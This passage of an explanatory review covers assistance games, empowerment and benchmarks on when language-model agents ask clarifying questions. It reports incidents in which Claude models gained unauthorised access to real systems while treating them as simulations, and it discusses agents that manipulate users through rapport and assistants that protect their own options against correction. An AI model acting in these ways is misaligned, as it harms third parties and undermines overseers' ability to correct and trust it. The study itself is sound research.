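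Neither version plans to gather information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people ask questions when they are confused, and suggest that assistants should plan to do the same.

### Learning guarantees and their conditions

Good results in simulation do not guarantee that an assistant will learn to work well with a particular person. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published algorithms that guarantee about 63% of the best fixed pair's reward, minus a shortfall called regret. Over T rounds, regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new policy through a sequence of actions, regret grows only with √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

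The 63% limit comes from a known hard problem. Suppose the human has three actions, which serve only as signals. The assistant can then have at most three different responses, and the players want the three that together satisfy as many of the human's preferences as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, for which no fast method can guarantee more than 63% of the best result unless P = NP.

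Besides a human who follows the algorithm, the guarantee requires other conditions that would be hard to meet in shared autonomy:

- Each round consists of one human action and one response, so the results don't cover long tasks such as building a house.
- The human's preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to what the players do. If an adversary could choose them in response, there are games with three preferences and two signals in which the players would lose at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they learned.
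- The assistant learns the reward after every round. A robot arm usually gets no such score.
- Computing time grows with the number of possible preferences, which rules out 10⁴⁰⁰ of them.

### Increasing what the person can do

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose that an assistant should stop trying to infer the goal and instead increase the person's ability to reach whatever they want. They measure this ability by empowerment, which is high when a person's actions can lead to many different outcomes. Formally, the empowerment of a state s is

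E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S_T is the state T steps later, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If nothing happens by chance, the maximum is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach.

A person on a grid with heavy boxes on all four sides can only stay where they are, so their empowerment over one step is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Moving one box away gives them two options and 1 bit, and clearing three sides gives them four options and 2 bits. Opening a second door to a room they can already enter does not increase their empowerment.

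Du and colleagues tested this in a simulation where four blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid. They compared it with assistants that inferred the goal. They averaged the number of steps over successful runs only.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
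| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |

The inferring assistants failed when they moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so both were stuck. An assistant that increased empowerment would have moved the block away, but it was slower, and inference worked better when the list of goals was short and correct.

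Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot that could not see the flags adjusted their commands. The researchers trained two copilots with a reward for landing in the right place, and gave one a small bonus for empowerment. They estimated empowerment roughly, by simulating ten random continuations and measuring how much the lander's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). They also rated the copilot with the bonus higher for control, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Since both copilots learned from successful landings, the study supports adding empowerment to a task reward, but not using it as a replacement.

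The rough estimate may not work in harder settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced a way to learn empowerment with neural networks. On grid tasks of moderate and high complexity, this method earned much higher rewards than Du and colleagues', which did worse than an assistant acting at random.

### When more options are not what the person wants

Reaching a goal often means giving up options. For example, a lander can move in many directions until it touches down. When Du and colleagues made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering. Similarly, a robot arm that only kept options open might hold the gripper between the cup and the bottle instead of letting the person grasp either one.

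Puig and colleagues argue that helping without knowing the goal would often be counterproductive in real homes. One of the helpers they tested drew goals at random, ignoring what the person was doing, and worked on the most common subgoal. It saved little time. This helper was based on the idea of empowerment but did not calculate it, so its failure is stronger evidence against ignoring the person's actions than against empowerment itself.

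Supporters reply that inferring what people want is also dangerous. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, point out that human values may be hard to express as a reward and may change over time, and that an AI that optimises them may learn to manipulate people. But as they acknowledge, empowerment is a stand-in for the person's reward in an assistance game. A designer who chooses it assumes that people value having options.

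Their method trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. The researchers cut human-written programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the next pieces of text were. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

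Eighteen people compared this assistant with a strong alternative, and 78% preferred it (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions than the alternative, and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often. They also deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, the method nearly tripled the success rate on difficult problems compared with assistants trained by ordinary imitation.

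The coding assistant never names a goal, but its suggestions still depend on what the programmer is likely to want. Text is predictable when most of the programs someone could be writing continue in the same way, so the assistant in effect does what the likely goals have in common. The Minecraft assistant that predicted the player's next action worked on a similar principle and was almost useless. Prediction may help programmers more because they mostly add text at the cursor, so finishing the next line saves them work. In Minecraft, two builders can work in different places, and an assistant that places the block its partner was about to place saves only one action, while one that builds the roof can save dozens.

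## From robot arms to language-model assistants

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reading the results. Like a robot arm, it often has to help someone without complete information about what they want. But someone using a joystick steers the arm throughout the task, while someone using an agent may type one sentence and come back hours later.

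The robot arms had five advantages: the list of possible goals was short, the user gave constant input, the arms acted in small, reversible steps, the user could see and judge the result, and the arms could not persuade the user to do anything. A language-model agent has some of these advantages only in part and lacks the others.

### Hours of work on one sentence

The arms built by Javdani and colleagues chose among three objects, but a written request leaves many more goals possible. If a request leaves five details open and each has four plausible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible goals. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes long reports. They found 203 cases in which a researcher rephrased a question after seeing an answer. In 176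 of them, the new version contained information missing from the first, most often about the question's scope.

An agent also gets much less input. Users can interrupt it, but many let it run. According to Anthropic figures reproduced by CFA UK, a society for investment professionals, new users of the coding agent Claude Code automatically approve all its actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces a default under which an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. The check can stop a dangerous command, but a safe command may still not be what the user wanted.

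Whether an agent's steps are small and reversible depends on the task. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can unsend a payment or an email that someone has already read.

Users can also spot a robot arm heading for the wrong bottle more easily than they can check a long report. When Wen and colleagues removed or blurred details in research questions, the agents' reports met fewer of the original questions' requirements. For the two agents whose citations they examined, though, the sources supported the claims about as well as before. A report that answers the wrong question can therefore look as well researched as one that answers the right one. Asking users to approve each step doesn't solve this, because people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

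Finally, a robot arm can pull its user toward a goal but can't argue for it, whereas an agent writes the explanations by which its user judges it. *CollabBench* (2026) had 15 people work with three versions of a language model. Two were trained to collaborate, and both needed significantly fewer steps than the untrained version. One of these was also trained in emotional tone, which made little difference to its speed but clearly raised satisfaction, especially trust. The study is small, but it suggests that an agent can gain trust without becoming more helpful. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, imagines an assistant that builds so much rapport with its users that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. Their approval would then be weak evidence that it was serving them well.

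### How often agents ask

An assistant could get some of the evidence that a joystick provides by asking the user questions. To test whether agents do this, researchers take a task with complete instructions, remove some of them, and let the agent question a simulated user.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with 285 tasks and five models. On tasks that mainly involved choosing and using tools, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of runs. On code repair tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking more questions did not always help more. Being able to ask raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points on the tool tasks, although Sonnet asked in only 73% of runs and asked fewer questions each time.

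The agents also responded to how disruptive an interruption seemed. When the prompt described the user as a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions in 300 runs and gained 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. When it described the user as waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added about 0.06 points each, compared with 0.13 for the 124 put to the executive. Sonnet seems to have dropped its less useful questions first, as an agent calculating the value of information would.

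Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to notice in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Each of their 300 tasks had three to five gaps or contradictions, and an agent had to resolve all of them to succeed. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Code tasks, full information | Code tasks, must ask |
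|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The drop is large partly because the scoring is strict, so a model can resolve most gaps and still fail most tasks. Opus resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in only 13% of attempts (0.6⁴), and would have a 34% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts.

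Asking everything at the start would not have worked either. When Opus could read the task description but not explore the database, it resolved only 11% of the gaps, because most of them became visible only during the work. Opus also did not always ask when it noticed a problem. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted its answer anyway.

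Newer models have the same difficulty. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. A language model played 44 users, such as retired people and managers with a deadline, and rephrased each task as those users might. Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rephrased ones. The agents could ask up to five questions per run but asked fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% of their questions concerned something the user had left out.

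Asking more questions would not have prevented all the lost points. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent dealt with what the user had asked for but got something wrong. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the loss. In another 11.2%, the agent had stopped where the user wanted it to, so these were not really failures. For example, one user wanted to confirm a fixed price before an offer went out. The agent stopped before sending the offer and got the top satisfaction rating, but failed the task. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks therefore gives agents lower scores for deferring to users.

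### When an answer comes too late

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the timing of an answer affects its value. They removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at set points during the run, whether or not the agent would have asked. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts when the missing information concerned the goal.

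| Agent learns the goal | Tool tasks | Code repair |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 83% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 86% |
| After 30% | 50% | 81% |
| After 50% | 44% | 67% |
| After 70% | 39% | 81% |
| After 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

The figures come from only 18 and 21 combinations of task and model, so small fluctuations mean little. In the tool tasks, which were short and usually had one correct approach, the goal barely helped by the last third of the run. In code repair it still helped near the end, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can recover from the wrong series of tool calls.

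In a separate test with simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, starting 50% of the way through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask about goals too late. That would be true in the tool tasks, but in the office tasks, learning the goal early made no reliable difference.

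A robot arm can move forward while it waits for evidence, and an agent can often do something similar. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes 30 actions on a quarterly report before finding out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. It could safely have collected the sales data, since both versions of the report require it, and asked which quarters the user meant before building the table.

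### What training changes

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggle to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones but use the answers well when they do ask questions. Interaction improved results on underspecified programming tasks by up to 74%. This suggests training should focus on recognising when to ask.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 120 tasks. The model earned 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being useful. At the end, the model earned a further reward for the share of gaps found. After training, it asked better questions and completed more unseen tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on code tasks, and vice versa.

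Prompting alone may not achieve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They train a model with one reward for when to ask and another for how to ask. The second depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. A question earns credit if the reply raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, but none if it stays the same. The model in *CLEAT* (2026), also trained to clarify, asks a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and in 83.95% of all cases it correctly judges whether a question is necessary.

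The strongest evidence from real users concerns writing. Ordinary training usually rewards a model for its next response, which favours answering immediately. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how the conversation might continue and rewards responses that lead to a good result later. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. These users stayed in the conversation, so the study provides little evidence about an agent that works alone for hours.

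### Keeping options open until the goal is known

If the user is away, the agent must decide what to do in the meantime. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study this problem in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, using a delayed-specification assistance game. The human reveals the whole reward function at a random time, and the assistant learns nothing about it before then. A taxi driver without a booking is in this position, and does well to wait near many likely customers.

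Turner and colleagues prove that the best plan for the waiting period balances the average reward before the answer against the ability to pursue whatever goal the human then reveals. If the answer has the same probability p of arriving at each step, the assistant can plan as if being in state s brought the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*(s)]

E is the average over the possible goals, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. V*(s) is the most reward the assistant could get from s onward if it knew the goal. The discount factor becomes (1 − p)γ. The problem is now an ordinary MDP, which is much easier to solve than a general POMDP.

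Suppose an agent is freeing disk space and can delete an old folder or archive it. There is a 90% chance that the user no longer needs the folder. In that case, deleting it is worth 1 per step and archiving it 0.8, because the archive takes up some space. If the user does need it, having the folder back in place is worth 1 per step and anything else is worth 0. The agent can restore an archived folder but not a deleted one. With γ = 0.9, the averages are:

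| Action | Reward per step before the answer | Value once the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.90 | 9.00 |
| Archive | 0.72 | 9.72 |

Archiving is better if p is above 0.2, which means an average wait of less than five steps. If the agent cares more about the future and γ is 0.99, archiving is better for average waits of up to 55 steps, and deleting the folder is better for longer ones. Turner and colleagues show that as the expected wait grows without limit, an assistant can do no better than maximise the average reward.

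This result is awkward for agents that work unattended, but it depends on how bad a mistake would be. If losing a needed folder were worth −10 per step instead of 0, deleting would have an average reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and archiving would be better no matter how long the wait. An agent that underestimates rare disasters will therefore keep too few options open.

Keeping options open can also be dangerous. The value in the formula measures what the assistant can do, unlike empowerment, which measures what the person can do. Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant protecting its own abilities may prevent people from correcting it.

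### Agents that discount evidence about their situation

To avoid irreversible harm, an agent also has to recognise when its actions have real effects. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

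Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real. In the case that worried the company most, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Separate copies of that model, which saw the same outputs without the earlier work, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers made the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

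Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack a computer. But the case shows a weakness in applying assistance games to these agents. In the theory, the assistant updates its belief on new evidence, and that belief determines what it does. Here, how the model interpreted the evidence seems to have depended on the task it was already pursuing.

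### Whether people have a reward function to infer

Stuart Russell bases safe assistance on three principles, which Benavoli and colleagues restate: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. This uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to ask questions, keep options open and accept correction. The debate about fully updated deference showed that this reason may disappear once the assistant expects to learn nothing more from the person.

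Spizzirri objects that people don't have the utility function that assistance games assume. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single scale can rank every outcome. Behaviour doesn't settle what matters to a person either, because a choice looks the same whether it comes from a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. An assistant could keep several objectives separate, but it eventually has to choose one action, and asking a person about every conflict would take too much of their time.

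A defender of assistance games can reply that most tasks don't require a complete ranking of human values. An assistant helping with a report needs to compare only a few possible reports and ask only about conflicts that would change what it does. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. He mainly objects to specifications that stop changing, especially in highly autonomous systems. This criticism partly applies to a standard assistance game, because the robot updates its belief about the reward but never adds to the set of possible rewards. The robot arm built by Zurek and colleagues avoids part of this problem by asking for demonstrations when no known goal fits.

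People may also not know their goals yet. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch et al., 2026) argues that people often discover or revise their goals while working with an AI. It proposes a lasting record that users can edit and that separates goals they have endorsed from those the system has only inferred. The proposal keeps Russell's idea of explicit uncertainty but drops the assumption of a fixed reward. The new risk is that an assistant that suggests goals can influence what people decide they want. Molinaro and colleagues therefore want people to shape and endorse the goals themselves, but have not yet tested the design.

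Incomplete preferences cause a more technical problem. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, so here too people can falsely appear unreliable in the way Benavoli and colleagues describe. Suppose a person cannot rank the answers in 30% of comparisons and flips a coin, and makes a mistake in 10% of the rest. Measured against any fixed ranking, their error rate appears to be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%. In the earlier off-switch example, a robot with 80% confidence stops deferring to a person who is wrong more than 20% of the time, so it would ignore this person even though they are right in 90% of the cases where they have a preference. Benavoli and colleagues propose keeping the uncertainty but letting the model represent options that a person cannot rank.

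### When several people want different things

A language-model assistant may serve people who disagree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people act and then maximises a combination of their rewards, such as the sum. This gives each person a reason to exaggerate or mislead. The paper uses Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting to prove that this problem has no general solution when the demonstrations matter much less than what the robot does afterwards. Unless a deterministic rule allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide, it cannot guarantee each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

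Fickinger and colleagues' partial remedy for misleading demonstrations is a form of shared control. People take turns operating the robot and live with the results, so anyone who gives a misleading demonstration gets a worse result that round. Suppose someone values option A at 0.6, B at 0.4 and C at 0. If they honestly choose A, the robot will later choose C, but if they pretend to prefer B, it will choose B. Ten misleading demonstrations lose them 10 × 0.2 = 2, and each later round gains them 0.4, so they come out ahead only if the robot acts for more than five rounds. Someone who writes a misleading instruction to a language-model agent loses almost nothing, and the agent may act on it for hours, so the incentive to mislead would be much stronger.

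Assistance also depends on whose instructions count. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an agent's owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, from the principal it acts for and from whoever assigns a particular task. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that an assistant could always give its system-level instructions priority over the user's. This makes conflicts predictable, but instead of finding a compromise, it makes whoever writes those instructions a dictator, in Gibbard's terms, wherever the two disagree.

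### Whether a trained network holds such a belief

A hidden-goal robot stores its belief about the user's goal as probabilities that engineers can inspect, but an ordinary language model has no such list of possible goals. When Wen and colleagues left details out of a question, the agents' search terms drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. The agents usually guessed the missing details instead of asking for them. Engineers also can't simply ask a model what it believes. Anthropic admits that its first report on the security incidents relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of their beliefs.

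Developers could give a language-model assistant an explicit belief about what the user wants, as in the Minecraft assistant. That works in Minecraft because a house divides into blocks, but nobody has found an equally convenient way to divide up everything a person might ask for in writing.

Another reply is that behaviour matters more than how the network represents uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues' model learned to ask better questions, and the skill carried over to a different kind of task. But the proofs about deference assume an assistant whose decisions follow from its uncertainty. A model trained to ask may have learned only that questions earn rewards in tasks like these. Database and programming tasks are also fairly similar, and neither tests whether an agent would accept a correction that stops it from finishing its work.
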